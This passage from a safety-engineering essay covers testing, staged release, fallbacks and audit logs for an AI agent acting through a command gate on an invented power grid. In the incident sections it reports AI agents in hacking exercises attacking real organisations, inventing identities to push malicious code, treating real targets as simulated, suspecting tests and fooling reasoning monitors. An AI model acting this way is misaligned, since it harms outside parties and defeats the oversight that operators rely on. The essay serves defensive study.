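- The tester must know which commands are hazardous without relying on the gate's own data and calculations.

An attacker who looks for the gate's weak points breaks the first condition. The operator therefore needs separate tests in which skilled people try to defeat the gate, and the rule of three does not apply to the results of those tests.

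### What the published grid test supports

In Rafy's test of TwinGridShield, the gate that predicts each command's effect, the 1,000 trials included 461 unsafe proposals (the 421 made under attack and 40 in ordinary conditions). The gate released none of them. By the rule of three, the 95% upper bound on its miss rate is 3 ÷ 461, or about 0.65%. On the invented network, a gate with that miss rate would make about one unsafe release every two years, 475 times the budget. TwinGridShield's miss rate may be much lower, but 461 unsafe proposals are too few to establish that.

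Rafy gives an upper limit of 0.76% on the gate's miss rate in the 500 attacked trials. However, 79 of those trials contained safe commands, so they provide no evidence about how often the gate misses unsafe ones.

There is also less evidence for some commands than for others. The gate refused 231 line openings, 165 changes to generators and 65 disconnections of load. With 65 trials, the limit for disconnections is 4.6%, so a fault that affected only those commands could easily have gone unnoticed. The test program also drew its unsafe commands from the eight most severe options in each scenario, so it probably included few borderline commands, where a small error in the data matters most. Like the original result, these limits apply to the code and not to a real network.

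### Why very low failure rates are out of reach

Long before AI agents, Butler and Finelli of NASA's Langley Research Center argued in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* that statistical methods cannot establish the reliability such conventional software needs, which they put at 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁹ failures an hour. By the rule of three, demonstrating 10⁻⁹ requires three billion hours without a failure, or 340 years on 1,000 machines. The invented network's budget of 1.1 × 10⁻⁷ an hour is at the easy end of that range.

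Butler and Finelli also found that reliability growth models, which extrapolate from the decline in failures as engineers fix faults, still require excessive testing.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, also found that dependability requirements are often near or beyond the state of the art, and that the obstacle is more often demonstrating that a system meets them than building it. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* points out that IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing at SIL 4, even though the standard acknowledges that ultra-high reliability is very difficult to demonstrate that way.

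Reliability is still worth quantifying. Ashmore (2014) argues in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in every case, and that those who only follow a standard may miss chances to reduce risk. On the invented network, 3,000 varied trials could show a miss rate below one in 1,000. The operator would then have to justify the remaining factor of 73 another way.

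### What prior evidence can add

The engineers have evidence about the gate besides its test results. For example, it may be a short program, written by conventional methods, with a solver check on every template. In *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011) study how to use expert judgement based on such evidence without overstating it. They assume that an expert can rarely be certain of a claim about reliability.

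Suppose an engineer is 99% sure that the gate misses no more than one hazardous proposal in 100,000. In the worst case, the other 1% stands for a gate that misses everything. The chance of missing the next hazardous proposal is then

0.99 × 0.00001 + 0.01 × 1 ≈ 0.01.

The 1% of doubt accounts for almost all of this, so expert confidence alone achieves little. Now suppose the gate passes 3,000 independent trials. That rules out a gate that misses everything. The worst remaining possibility is a gate that misses about one proposal in 3,000, and even after allowing for it, the chance of missing the next proposal falls to about 1.1 in 100,000. This meets the budget with 3,000 trials instead of 219,000.

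The result depends on the engineer's 99% figure, which the 3,000 trials cannot justify. Wrong specifications caused many of the accidents that HSE studied, so any such figure is doubtful unless independent reviewers have checked the limits too.

### When two layers fail together

Adding a second check can also reduce the testing. Suppose a hazardous proposal has to get past both the token's limits and a separate program that predicts its physical effect. If each check misses one in 270 hazardous proposals and their misses are independent, both miss the same proposal once in 270 × 270 ≈ 73,000, which meets the budget. About 810 clean trials of each check would support that claim.

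The multiplication fails if the second check tends to miss the same proposals as the first. The correct calculation is the first check's miss rate times the share of *those misses* that the second check also misses:

| Share of the first check's misses that the second also misses | Both miss | Unsafe releases on the invented network |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 270 (independent) | 1 in 73,000 | One in 1,000 years |
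| 1 in 10 | 1 in 2,700 | One in 37 years |
| 1 in 2 | 1 in 540 | One in 7 years |
| All | 1 in 270 | One in 4 years |

A shared cause is the obvious reason for this. If both checks use an equipment register that gives the wrong rating for L7, both will allow the same overload. But two checks with no common part can also fail together if some proposals are harder to judge than others. Suppose neither check ever misses the 99% of hazardous proposals that are easy to judge, and each independently misses 37% of the rest. Each check still misses one in 270 hazardous proposals overall, but both miss 0.01 × 0.37 × 0.37 of them, or one in 730, which gives an unsafe release every ten years.

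Testing cannot easily rule this out. Some designers of critical software have relied on several versions of a program, written by separate programmers, and assumed that the versions fail independently. Butler and Finelli conclude in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments cannot justify that assumption at very low failure rates, because testing the combined versions directly takes as many trials as testing a single very reliable program.

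Engineers can still look for shared failures by deliberately giving the first check a wrong rating, an old reading or a mistyped limit, and counting how often the second check catches the resulting error. This doesn't give a failure rate for normal use, but if one wrong register entry makes both checks fail, the engineers know not to multiply the two checks' failure rates to estimate how often both will fail.

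The argument is stronger when the second layer is so simple that it may have no design faults. *On the Probability of Perfection of Software-based Systems*, a thesis from City, University of London, examines this kind of reasoning for two-channel systems. On the invented network, the simple layer could be a wired interlock that blocks any command to open L8 while L7 is open. Suppose the gate misses one in 1,000 of these hazardous openings, and the engineers judge the chance of any fault in the interlock's design to be 1%. The chance that both fail is then at most 0.001 × 0.01, or one in 100,000.

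This calculation uses the chance that the interlock has a fault rather than how often it fails, so it doesn't assume that the two layers tend to fail on different proposals. The two judgements must still be unrelated, and an error in the network diagram could undermine both. The engineers have to account for broken parts separately, and the interlock covers only this hazard.

### Using simulation without trusting it too far

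Simulation can create situations that rarely occur on a real network, such as a storm that disconnects two lines while a crew is working on a third. It also lets the agent make a dangerous mistake without hurting anyone. The main risk is that the simulator and the gate share an error, as in Rafy's first experiment.

The engineers should make the simulated network differ from the gate's model, with wrong ratings, late readings and missing reports of relay trips. They should also compare the simulator with recordings from the real network, because without that comparison even a million trials are evidence only about the simulator.

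### Agents that acted on real systems during tests

Testing an agent can cause harm. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, ran hacking exercises 122 times with seven AI models. To measure the models' full ability, it switched off the filters that normally block hacking. It also let the agents use the internet to download tools. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents in 10 of the runs took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two.

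In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project and invented identities to persuade a maintainer to accept it, but the maintainer refused. AISI found no resulting harm, but noted that in several cases the outcome depended on human vigilance rather than a technical barrier.

AISI concluded that the agents did these things to complete the task. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions made it appear that there was no permitted solution, but agents also broke the bounds when they had what they needed. Nobody had told them not to act on the open internet. AISI detected the unusual traffic afterwards through its general security monitoring, because it had no monitor designed to watch the exercise as it ran.

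Anthropic reported four similar incidents in which Claude models gained access to outside organisations' systems during hacking exercises. The instructions stated that the agents were in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. In *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), Anthropic first described three of the incidents as closer to operational failures. After further analysis, it concluded that the models had also been reckless and had interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing.

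In one of these cases, Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company, but assumed the company was part of the exercise because it was reachable and shared the fictional target's name. The instructions did not list which systems were in scope. When Anthropic reran parts of the episode with added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead much less often. An agent on the invented network might similarly treat any switch it can reach as one it is allowed to operate, unless its limits rule that out.

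Anthropic's tests before release had not revealed behaviour this serious. None of them included an exercise that had no solution within its bounds and gave mixed signs of whether it was simulated or real. An operator should include tasks like that, such as an overload that no permitted command can relieve, and check that the agent stops and reports the problem.

Anthropic also found that an agent and its monitor can fail for the same reason. Monitors that read the agents' reasoning afterwards would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the model's argument that its surroundings were simulated convinced the monitor too. Anthropic's newer monitors, which block actions as they happen, reliably caught the behaviour in tests. The gate on the invented network should likewise ignore the agent's explanation.

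These exercises show that the test bench needs its own hazard analysis, though they don't show how often an agent would misbehave in a control room, because they were hacking exercises run without the usual filters. The bench should have no network path to the live plant and no credentials that live equipment accepts. Someone should verify both before each series of tests instead of relying on a statement in the agent's instructions. AISI reports in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) that it paused its highest-risk exercises until it had tightened internet access, introduced live monitoring and reviewed how it designs tests.

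### Models that suspect they are being tested

The rule of three assumes that the agent behaves in tests as it does in use. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) gives reason to doubt this. In 96% of runs of one pre-release test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated (also reported by the Chinese news site 凤凰网 in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控*, 2026). In an earlier study of Claude models, AISI warned that a model that recognises a test may change its behaviour, making the results less reliable.

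Suppose the invented agent completes 300 test runs with no hazardous proposals. The rule of three would put the share of runs with such a proposal below 1%. But if the agent considered in 288 of those runs (96%) that it might be in a test, only the other 12 show how it behaves when it does not consider this. Those 12 runs can rule out only rates above about 22%.

That is a pessimistic reading, because the agent may consider that it is being tested without believing it. It might also have the same suspicion in real use, so its behaviour might not change. But a model can suspect a test without writing it down, so the 12 runs may not be free of suspicion either.

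Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated AISI's incident in simulation. Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated, but it also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The paper recommends that testers treat such behaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. An operator should not dismiss a hazardous proposal just because the agent wrote that the network was not real.

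If the agent suspects it is being tested, the evidence about the agent is weakened much more than the evidence about the gate. A gate that checks only the command and the network data produces the same result whatever the agent believes, so engineers can test it with prepared commands and no agent. The permitted miss rate, however, depends on their assumption that 1% of proposals are hazardous, which may be wrong. The safety case should state how high that share could go before the gate no longer meets its target.

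### Releasing the agent in stages

Tests before release leave many questions unanswered, so the agent should gain authority gradually. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* argues that control should centre on staged deployment, live monitoring, incident handling and repeated authorisation rather than on tests before release. The joint guidance from May 2026 gives no figures for moving between stages, so the operator should set them beforehand. *Beyond accuracy* (2026) notes that the EU AI Act requires testers of high-risk systems to define metrics and probabilistic thresholds in advance.

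In *replay*, the agent works through recorded alarms and measurements. Two years of records from the invented network would yield about 14,600 proposals, of which about 146 would be hazardous. Replay is cheap and safe, but the recordings show only what happened after the engineers' actions. If the agent chooses differently, a simulator has to estimate what would have happened.

In *shadow running*, the agent receives live data and the gate decides on each proposal, but nothing goes to the equipment. This exposes late readings, clock errors and false refusals that a simulator might not reproduce. The agent also sees fewer signs that it is being tested, at least until it notices that L7 is still overloaded after the gate approves raising G1. Ninety days would yield 1,800 proposals, about 18 of them hazardous. That is enough to estimate the hazardous share at between 0.6% and 1.6%, but it provides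 almost no evidence of whether the gate meets a target of missing only one in 73,000 hazardous proposals.

The operator has to decide what to record before shadow running begins. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) warns that information about exposure, failures and operating conditions may be impossible to recover later. The log for the invented network should therefore include the failures and the total number of proposals, which is needed to calculate a failure rate. It should also include the state of every line and the versions of the model, the template and the gate.

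In the next stage, the agent's commands take effect, but only after a person approves each one. *A Governance-Aware Large Language Model Orchestrated Agentic Digital Twin* (2026) describes such a design for transmission network control rooms. A layer that the model cannot bypass requires human approval for any action with side effects, and the figures operators see come from the network calculations instead of the model's text.

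The invented operator might adopt the following criteria for changes to G1. The figures illustrate the method and are not recommendations.

| Stage | Move up when | Move down when |
|---|---|---|
| Replay and simulation | The gate misses none of 3,000 varied hazardous proposals, and engineers have explained every hazardous proposal from the agent | Not applicable |
| Shadow running | After at least 1,800 proposals, the hazardous share is below 2% with 95% confidence, and false refusals are below a limit set for the task | The gate would have released a hazardous proposal |
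| A person approves each command | 500 commands have taken effect without an unsafe release, covering both high and low demand | Approvers miss more planted errors in simulator trials than the safety case allows |
| The agent raises G1 by up to 0.5 MW alone | Another 1,000 commands meet the same conditions | At least 10 of the last 500 proposals were hazardous |
| The agent raises G1 by up to 2 MW alone | No further stage | The same |

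Any unsafe release should return the agent to shadow running, even if it caused no damage, until the engineers have found and corrected the cause. The trigger of 10 hazardous proposals in 500 allows for chance. If the hazardous share is still 1%, the operator should expect five in 500 and would see 10 or more only about 3% of the time. But 500 proposals take 25 days at 20 a day, so a sudden cluster of hazardous proposals should also trigger a move down without waiting for the count.

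Time without an accident is a poor reason to promote the agent. By the rule of three, a year without an unsafe release shows only that the rate is below three a year. A quiet year may also have had few of the conditions that make commands dangerous, so the operator should check whether it included storms, repairs and periods of very high demand. The strongest case for each promotion is the physical limit on what the agent can do. If the engineers have shown that a wrong change of 0.5 MW cannot overload any line, the operator can tolerate more uncertainty about how often the agent will make one.

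### Changes that require new tests

Test results apply only to the version tested. In Anthropic's simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and Mythos 5.1 about 30%. An update could also make an agent worse at a task its developer never tested. The operator should fix the model version in its contract and treat any replacement as a new agent.

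| Change | What the old tests no longer support | What to repeat |
|---|---|---|
| Model, its settings or its standing instructions | The share of hazardous proposals and the response to refusals | Replay, attack tests and shadow running |
| New tool, data source or helper agent | The same, and the claim that no path bypasses the gate | The above, plus the bypass test with the gate off |
| Template for the limits | Which commands the gate can release | The solver check and hazardous proposals for that template |
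| Gate software or its map of equipment addresses | The gate's miss rate | All the gate's trials, and the bypass test |
| New line, rating, sensor or relay setting | The physical predictions, and possibly the list of hazards | The hazard analysis, the network calculations and replay for the affected area |
| Approval screen, staffing or workload | How often people catch errors | The approval trials |

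If the model changes but the gate does not, tests that sent prepared commands to the gate remain valid, and the operator need not repeat them. However, the test bench may no longer be safe with the new model. AISI had accepted the risk of open internet access with earlier models and says it did not revisit that decision quickly enough as the models became more capable.

The shift engineer cannot retest the system each time she signs a token, so the engineers should test each template at its extremes, with the largest amounts, the longest period and the worst permitted state of the network. A token within those bounds then needs no new test. The plant can also change unexpectedly, for example when a storm puts two lines out of service. If the tests did not cover that arrangement, the gate should stop accepting the agent's commands, and the agent should only advise until the lines return or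 the engineers have tested the new arrangement.

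## What to do when a command is refused, expires or goes wrong

The operator has to decide in advance what happens after each refusal, expiry or failure, because physical equipment, such as an overheating power line, keeps changing while someone looks into the problem. A gate for office software can usually refuse any doubtful command, because a file or a payment stays as it was in the meantime.

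### How long the equipment can wait

Suppose a tank overflows at 10 metres, and its level is at 8 metres and rising by 0.2 metres a minute. An agent proposes to cut the inflow, and the gate refuses because a reading is out of date. The time left is

(10 − 8) ÷ 0.2 = 10 minutes.

A refusal is safe only if the fallback finishes before the equipment reaches an unsafe state. Within that time, a person or another controller has to notice the refusal, choose a response and carry it out. If the level were already at 9.8 metres, only one minute would remain, and the plant would need an automatic response.

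Four fallbacks are common. *Stopping* halts the equipment. *Holding* keeps it running at its last setting. *Moving to a safe state* usually takes several planned steps. *Handing over* gives control to a backup, which may be a simpler controller or a person.

| Fallback | Power grid | Chemical process | Moving vehicle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | Unsuitable, because customers lose their supply | Suits a simple pump; dangerous if a reactor goes on producing heat without cooling | Suits a quiet street; dangerous in a live freeway lane |
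| Hold the last setting | Suits a generator for a few minutes while demand is steady | Suits a steady process; dangerous if temperature or pressure is rising | Unsuitable, because the road and traffic change |
| Move to a safe state | Suits a switching sequence that can return to an earlier arrangement | Usually best for a serious fault: stop the feed and keep cooling | Usually best: slow down and leave the traffic lanes |
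| Hand over | Usually best: conventional automation first, then staff | Suits slow faults, with automatic protection for fast ones | Suits a driver who is ready, or a slow decision by remote staff |

A fallback can also be incomplete. Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, recalled cars in May 2026 because of how they responded to flooded lanes. According to *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) from NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, a car on a faster road that detected a flooded lane it might be unable to cross could slow down without stopping, so it could still drive into the water.

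### A switching sequence that outlasts its token

Williams's rule that a refused command must have no partial effect works for a single command. If one message would open two switches but the token covers only one, the gate should refuse the whole message. The rule does not address jobs that take several commands.

Suppose the engineers of the invented network have written a 20-minute sequence that moves the hospital from L7 to L8 and isolates L7 for repair. While both lines are connected, a short circuit would draw more current than the hospital's switches can interrupt, so the engineers allow both to be connected for at most five minutes. The shift engineer signs at 14:00, and her authority lasts for the draft's default window of 512 seconds, or 8 minutes 32 seconds. In the table, we assume that she renews it as soon as it first expires.

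| Time | Planned step or event | If the gate refuses everything after this |
|---|---|---|
| 14:00 | The engineer signs | The hospital stays on L7, safely |
| 14:01 | L8 closes at its source end | L8 is live but carries no load; safe |
| 14:02 to 14:06 | The gate checks the voltage on L8 each minute | Same |
| 14:07 | L8 closes at the hospital end | Both lines supply the hospital; unsafe after 14:12 |
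| 14:08:32 | First expiry | Same |
| 14:10 | L7 opens at the hospital end | The hospital stays on L8, safely |
| 14:13 | L7 opens at its source end | L7 is dead; safe |
| 14:17:04 | Second expiry | Same |
| 14:18 | L7's earthing switch closes | L7 is ready for the crew; safe |
| 14:20 | The gate confirms the readings | The job is finished |

If the engineer does not renew the authorisation at 14:08:32, the gate refuses the 14:10 command to open L7. No part of that command takes effect, which complies with the draft. But the job is left half finished, and from 14:12 a short circuit could destroy a switch and cut off the hospital. The second expiry is harmless by comparison. The earthing can wait because the hospital is on L8 and nobody is working on L7 yet.

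Applying the rule to the whole sequence would not help. To leave nothing half done at 14:10, the gate would have to reopen L8, which is a new command and needs a valid token. Database software can cancel a half-finished transaction because it hides the intermediate steps until the end, but each step on a power network takes effect immediately.

A token's own conditions can also stop a switching sequence partway. The limits described earlier for relieving L7 cancel the token when any line enters or leaves service. Here, that rule would cancel it at 14:07, because closing L8 puts a line into service. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) reports the same effect in software. Five language models each grouped two changes to a record, both approved for version 7. The first change created version 8, which voided the approval for the second, so the protected system refused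 the second every time. Three models then completed the job under fresh approval, and two left it half done. A token for a switching sequence therefore has to list the changes the sequence will make and be cancelled only by other changes.

### Renewal, a longer token or a way back

*Renewal* keeps the engineer involved and the windows short. Three windows together last 25 minutes 36 seconds, so she can sign a little early each time and still cover the job. But she has to sign on time twice, and she is most likely to miss a renewal when something else on the network needs her attention.

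*A token for the whole sequence*, valid for 25 minutes, prevents both expiries. The longer validity is less of a concern if the token fixes the steps and their order, and the gate checks the state of the lines before each step. But conditions can still change after the engineer gives her approval. If a storm arrives at 14:09 and she cancels the token, both lines remain connected, just as they would after an expiry.

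*A pre-authorised return step* covers that case. Before the sequence starts, the engineer also signs an instruction to reopen L8 at the hospital end if the main token lapses after 14:07. This authority has to outlast the main token. The gate or conventional automation should carry out the step without the agent, since the engineer may have cancelled the token because the agent was misbehaving. The step also needs its own conditions. If L7 trips at 14:09, L8 is the hospital's only supply, and reopening it would cut the hospital off. Once L7 has opened as planned, the safest course is to leave both lines as they are.

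| Method | At the first expiry | At the second expiry | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Renewal | Continues if the engineer signs by 14:10 | Earthing waits for her signature | She may be busy or unreachable |
| Token for the whole sequence | Does not arise | Does not arise | Cancelling it can still strand the job |
| Pre-authorised way back | The hospital returns to L7 | The network stays as it is | The return can itself be hazardous |

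The engineers can also prevent the problem with a simple check before 14:07. At that moment, the first window has 92 seconds left, but the network will not reach another safe state until 14:10, three minutes later. The gate should wait while the hospital is still on L7 alone and ask for a renewal there. In general, it should begin a step that leads out of a safe state only if

remaining authority > time to the next safe state + a margin for delays.

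The three-minute stretch fits easily within a fresh 512-second window. For this job, the best choice is probably a single token for the whole sequence, with fixed steps and a signed rollback procedure. Renewal at safe points suits longer work. Williams's draft includes none of these measures.

### Checking authority at the moment of effect

An approval can lapse between the gate's check and the action. Santos-Grueiro proposes *commit-time authorisation*, under which the system checks authority in the same indivisible step that makes a change permanent. At that moment, a single justification must supply all of these:

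- a live approval for this exact action
- facts that are still true, such as the version of the record that the approver saw
- completion of any earlier steps on which the action depends
- a match between the approved action and the one about to run
- a route to execution that nobody has cancelled

If *C* is the set of justifications on offer, the system acts only if

there is some *J* in *C* for which all five conditions hold.

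The gate must not combine conditions met by different justifications. Suppose the engineer on the invented network approves opening L7 while L8 is out of service. L8 returns, she approves the opening again under the new conditions, and then she withdraws this newer approval. A badly designed gate could allow the command because the older approval is still live and the newer one matches the present network, even though no live approval covers opening L7 in the network's present state.

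Santos-Grueiro found 17 published security flaws in three agent products that involved approvals of this kind. In 12, the approval did not cover what the product then did. In the other five, the approval survived a change that should have ended it, such as someone rewriting a script after a person had approved running it. In tests where conditions changed between approval and execution, LangChain, a widely used agent framework, showed the same weakness and carried out all 28 affected changes. With the new check in place, the system refused all 28.

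Notifying the agent when approval or relevant facts change also reduces unauthorised actions. In 36 runs, the owner of a record withdrew approval or changed a relevant fact partway through the task. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol completed the unauthorised change 25 times without a notice and once with one. For Google's Gemma 4, a smaller model, the count fell from 34 to 10. The gate on the invented network should therefore notify the agent as soon as a token lapses, but it still has to check each command, because authority can lapse after the notice.

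Agents were less reliable at recovering from a refusal. In some runs with the check in place, the agent could still finish by a permitted route, such as refreshing an outdated fact. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 30 of 42 such runs and Claude Sonnet 5.5 in 16 of 42. In a separate test where the instructions named an authorised fallback, the three strongest models used it in 11 of 12 runs. The invented operator should write down the fallback in advance and, where delay is dangerous, have conventional automation carry it out.

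The method has a drawback for control rooms, because a cancelled command can still run if the approval service and the equipment are on separate systems. In that case, the approval service issues a short-lived, single-use reservation for one action, which can remain valid after the engineer cancels. If the reservation lasts *τ* and each clock is within *ε* of the true time, the equipment may act on it up to *τ* + 2*ε* after issue. With a ten-second reservation and clocks accurate to one second, that is 12 seconds, so a command cancelled one second after issue could still run 11 seconds after the cancellation.

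Very short reservations cause false refusals instead. In one test on a desktop computer, requests queued for so long that almost none finished within 100 milliseconds. When 16 requests competed to change the same record, one succeeded and the other 15 failed because the first change made their information out of date. During a storm, several proposals for one substation could fail this way just when they are needed. A command to G1 should not fail because someone relabelled an unrelated switch. Santos-Grueiro found that tying each approval only to the facts relevant to its action avoided unnecessary refusals.

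### Why undoing a command is another command

Santos-Grueiro's proofs assume that the check and the change happen together, which database software can ensure by locking the record. Nobody can lock a power network in this way, so the gate can establish only that the command was authorised when it left the gate.

After that, the operator can only issue another command, which has its own hazards. Closing L7 again restores the current, but it could electrocute a crew that has started work or feed power into a short circuit. A large generator may need hours to restart after a shutdown. If an agent adds the wrong ingredient to a batch of chemicals, closing the valve does not remove it.

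The hazard analysis should treat each undo step as a separate command and check whether it is safe in every state in which someone might need it. If an action has no safe undo, it has to be safeguarded in advance by separate approval or a smaller first step.

### When the gate, its link or the approver is missing

If the gate fails, the agent must lose its access to the equipment, but the engineers must keep theirs. That requires a manual route that does not pass through the gate, and relays that work without it. Letting the agent's commands through unchecked during an outage would remove the protection when staff are already busy.

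A silent failure is more dangerous than an obvious one. The US–Canada task force's *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004) describes how the alarm software in an Ohio control room failed that day and the operators did not realise for more than an hour. The gate should send a regular signal that it is working, and a separate device should raise an alarm if the signal stops.

A standby gate can take over if it has the same records. Suppose the agent has already used the 3 MW that its token allows for G1. If the standby starts counting from zero, the agent can raise G1 by another 3 MW. A standby that lacks an up-to-date running total or list of used tokens should require a new token.

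When the network link fails, the gate may send a command such as "open L7" and receive no reply. The command may never have arrived, or the switch may have opened and the reply been lost. Resending a command without checking is risky, especially for relative changes. "Raise G1 by 1 MW", sent twice, can raise output by 2 MW, whereas "set G1 to 6 MW" has the same result however often it arrives. The engineers should prefer absolute settings and have the gate read the equipment's state before it resends anything. A delayed command may arrive after conditions have changed, so a device in the substation should discard commands older than a set age.

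The AI model itself can become unavailable. In Santos-Grueiro's tests, Anthropic's filter against cyber misuse refused 107 of Claude Fable 5's 288 runs on one set of tasks. The filter also covers harmless security work. An operator who uses a commercial model should plan for a similar interruption between 14:07 and 14:10.

The person who approves a command may also be unavailable. Malik and colleagues report that Microsoft's cloud-network system needs the delegating person's active session and checks on every tool call that the login is still fresh. A login that lapses partway through a job would block the next step. Elevated access for configuration changes lasts at most eight hours, and agents can get it only through a playbook. Several people must approve production writes, and agents cannot start the approval process.

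For the invented network, the simplest answer is to name a deputy who can renew or cancel every active token. At a shift change, the incoming engineer should review those tokens and sign again, or let them end at the next safe state. Williams also allows an organisation to be the principal, so a token would stay valid when one person leaves. The log would then need to name whoever was on duty to show who had approved the work.

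### Emergency override

An override can either stop the agent or carry out a command that the gate has refused. Anyone in the control room should be able to stop the agent with one action and without giving a reason. If a sequence is in progress, stopping the agent should also start the signed way back, because stopping at 14:09 would otherwise leave both lines connected.

Carrying out a refused command needs tighter control, because the person who does so takes on the whole risk that the gate was there to prevent. Malik and colleagues reserve direct access to network devices for human operators under an emergency "break-glass" procedure that bypasses the normal rules. AI agents and automated workflows cannot use it. This is a good model for a power network, because if an agent could declare an emergency, an attacker could plant a note that persuades it to do so.

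On the invented network, an override of this kind might work as follows:

- The engineer uses her own credentials and a route that bypasses the gate.
- It covers named equipment for 15 minutes and leaves the relays active.
- The system alerts a second person at once, but does not wait for a reply.
- All the agent's tokens for that equipment are suspended.
- A recorder separate from the gate stores each command, the refusal that led to the override, and the readings at the time.
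- The agent regains authority only after the gate has read the new state of the lines and the engineer has signed a new token.

The person who overrides a limit should explain her reasons afterwards, because writing them down first could take minutes that the hospital does not have. The operator should review every override within days. Frequent justified overrides suggest that the limits are too tight.

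Outsiders may also need an override. *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (California Department of Motor Vehicles, 2026) describes rules that give emergency crews access to a driverless vehicle's manual override. Companies must answer crews' calls within 30 seconds. Officials can also mark out an emergency zone electronically, and a company must direct its vehicles to leave within two minutes. A car that stopped there might block a fire engine. The equivalent for a grid operator is a phone line that firefighters can call to have a fallen cable disconnected, staffed by someone with the authority to do it.

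### How long people need to take over

Most of the evidence on takeover times comes from driving. *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles* (Eriksson and Stanton, 2017) reports that 26 people in a simulator took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds to resume control when nothing urgent was happening. The spread matters more than the average here, because a fallback that gives everyone ten seconds fails for drivers who need longer. People may also resume control before they understand the situation.

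These times do not apply to a control room. A driver can see the road, but the shift engineer has to work out which steps the agent has completed, which lines are in service and what the gate refused. If the gate alerts her at 14:10, she has two minutes before the network becomes unsafe. California's 30-second limit does not apply either, because it limits the time taken to answer a call, not to solve the problem.

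The operator should time takeovers in its own simulator, from the alert to the correct command, and include trials in which the engineer is on the phone or away from the desk. As with the approval trials, 29 successes in a row would show with 95% confidence that fewer than one takeover in ten misses the deadline. If one in ten is too many, the fallback has to be automatic. The alert should state the current condition, the deadline and the safe options, such as "Both lines connected. Open L7 or L8 before 14:12."

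### Waymo's closed freeways

Waymo's cars had permission to carry passengers on freeways in 2026 but repeatedly drove into sections closed for construction. On 11 and 19 April, six cars in Phoenix passed signs marking the entry ramps as closed. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into closed lanes. The software had either failed to recognise the construction zones or given too much priority to avoiding other hazards, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which Waymo submitted.

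Waymo restricted freeway driving after each set of incidents. In June it began updating the software on 3,871 vehicles so that they recognise construction zones better and slow down when they might be in one. It also added measures to keep cars out of planned closures and gave remote staff more ability to help. Waymo began to resume freeway driving on 25 June, nine days after the update started.

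The problem returned in November. On the 5th, three Waymo cars entered an active closure on Route 101 near Burlingame. The next day, a Waymo car tried to pass police cars that were holding back traffic on Interstate 280, and an officer swerved in front of it to slow it down (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*). On 11 November, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways. The department called the repeated entries an "imminent hazard to public safety" and will keep the ban until Waymo shows it has an effective fix, according to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*. Waymo then paused freeway rides in every market, for the second time that year, but continued rides on city streets.

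Waymo filed two more recalls, which cover all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). One concerns closed lanes, and Waymo was still working on the remedy (Claims Journal, 2026, *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control*). The other followed a collision in which a car obeyed an officer's directions at a junction and then something briefly blocked its view of the officer. This is close to a token expiring mid-operation, because the car lost its guidance after it had begun to move.

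A token authorising "drive to the airport by freeway" would have passed every check in these cases. The permission was valid, but road conditions had moved outside what the system could handle. A fallback that starts when the car recognises a construction zone cannot help if the car fails to recognise it. Information that does not depend on the car's cameras, such as a list of closures used to block those roads in advance, could help, but the list would miss unplanned closures.

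Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from the closed-lane events, but construction workers were at risk, and there were too few incidents to show how often such an entry would injure someone. The problem's return is stronger evidence, because it shows that the June update did not fix it. Nine days was too short to tell whether it had. Claims Journal reports a similar pattern with stopped school buses, where most of the illegal passes under investigation came after Waymo said it had deployed a fix. An operator should therefore repeat the staged release for a corrected agent. California's decision to remove freeways but leave city streets is a useful example of cutting back only the authority that caused the problem.

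### What an investigator needs to reconstruct events

The draft's compulsory log fields show whether the gate passed or refused a class of action, and when. An investigator would need much more than that to work out why the hospital lost its supply at 14:12.

| Question | Record |
|---|---|
| What did the agent have permission to do? | The full token and every renewal, expiry and cancellation, with the time each one reached the gate |
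| What did it propose? | The exact command, and the material the agent had read |
| Why did the gate decide as it did? | Each check and its result, the readings used and their age, and the versions of the gate, model and template |
| What reached the equipment? | The message sent, any repeats, and whether a reply arrived |
| What happened physically? | Switch positions, currents and relay trips, from instruments the agent cannot alter |
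| Who knew, and when? | Alerts, what the screen showed, approvals and shift changes |
| How did the fallback work? | The steps of the way back, any override, and the time the network reached a safe state |

The records need timestamps from a shared, accurate clock. If the gate's log is 20 seconds behind the substation's, a cancellation issued after a command had gone out may appear to have come before it. The task force on the 2003 blackout reported that investigators had to piece together thousands of data items, and that wider use of synchronised recorders would have made this much faster.

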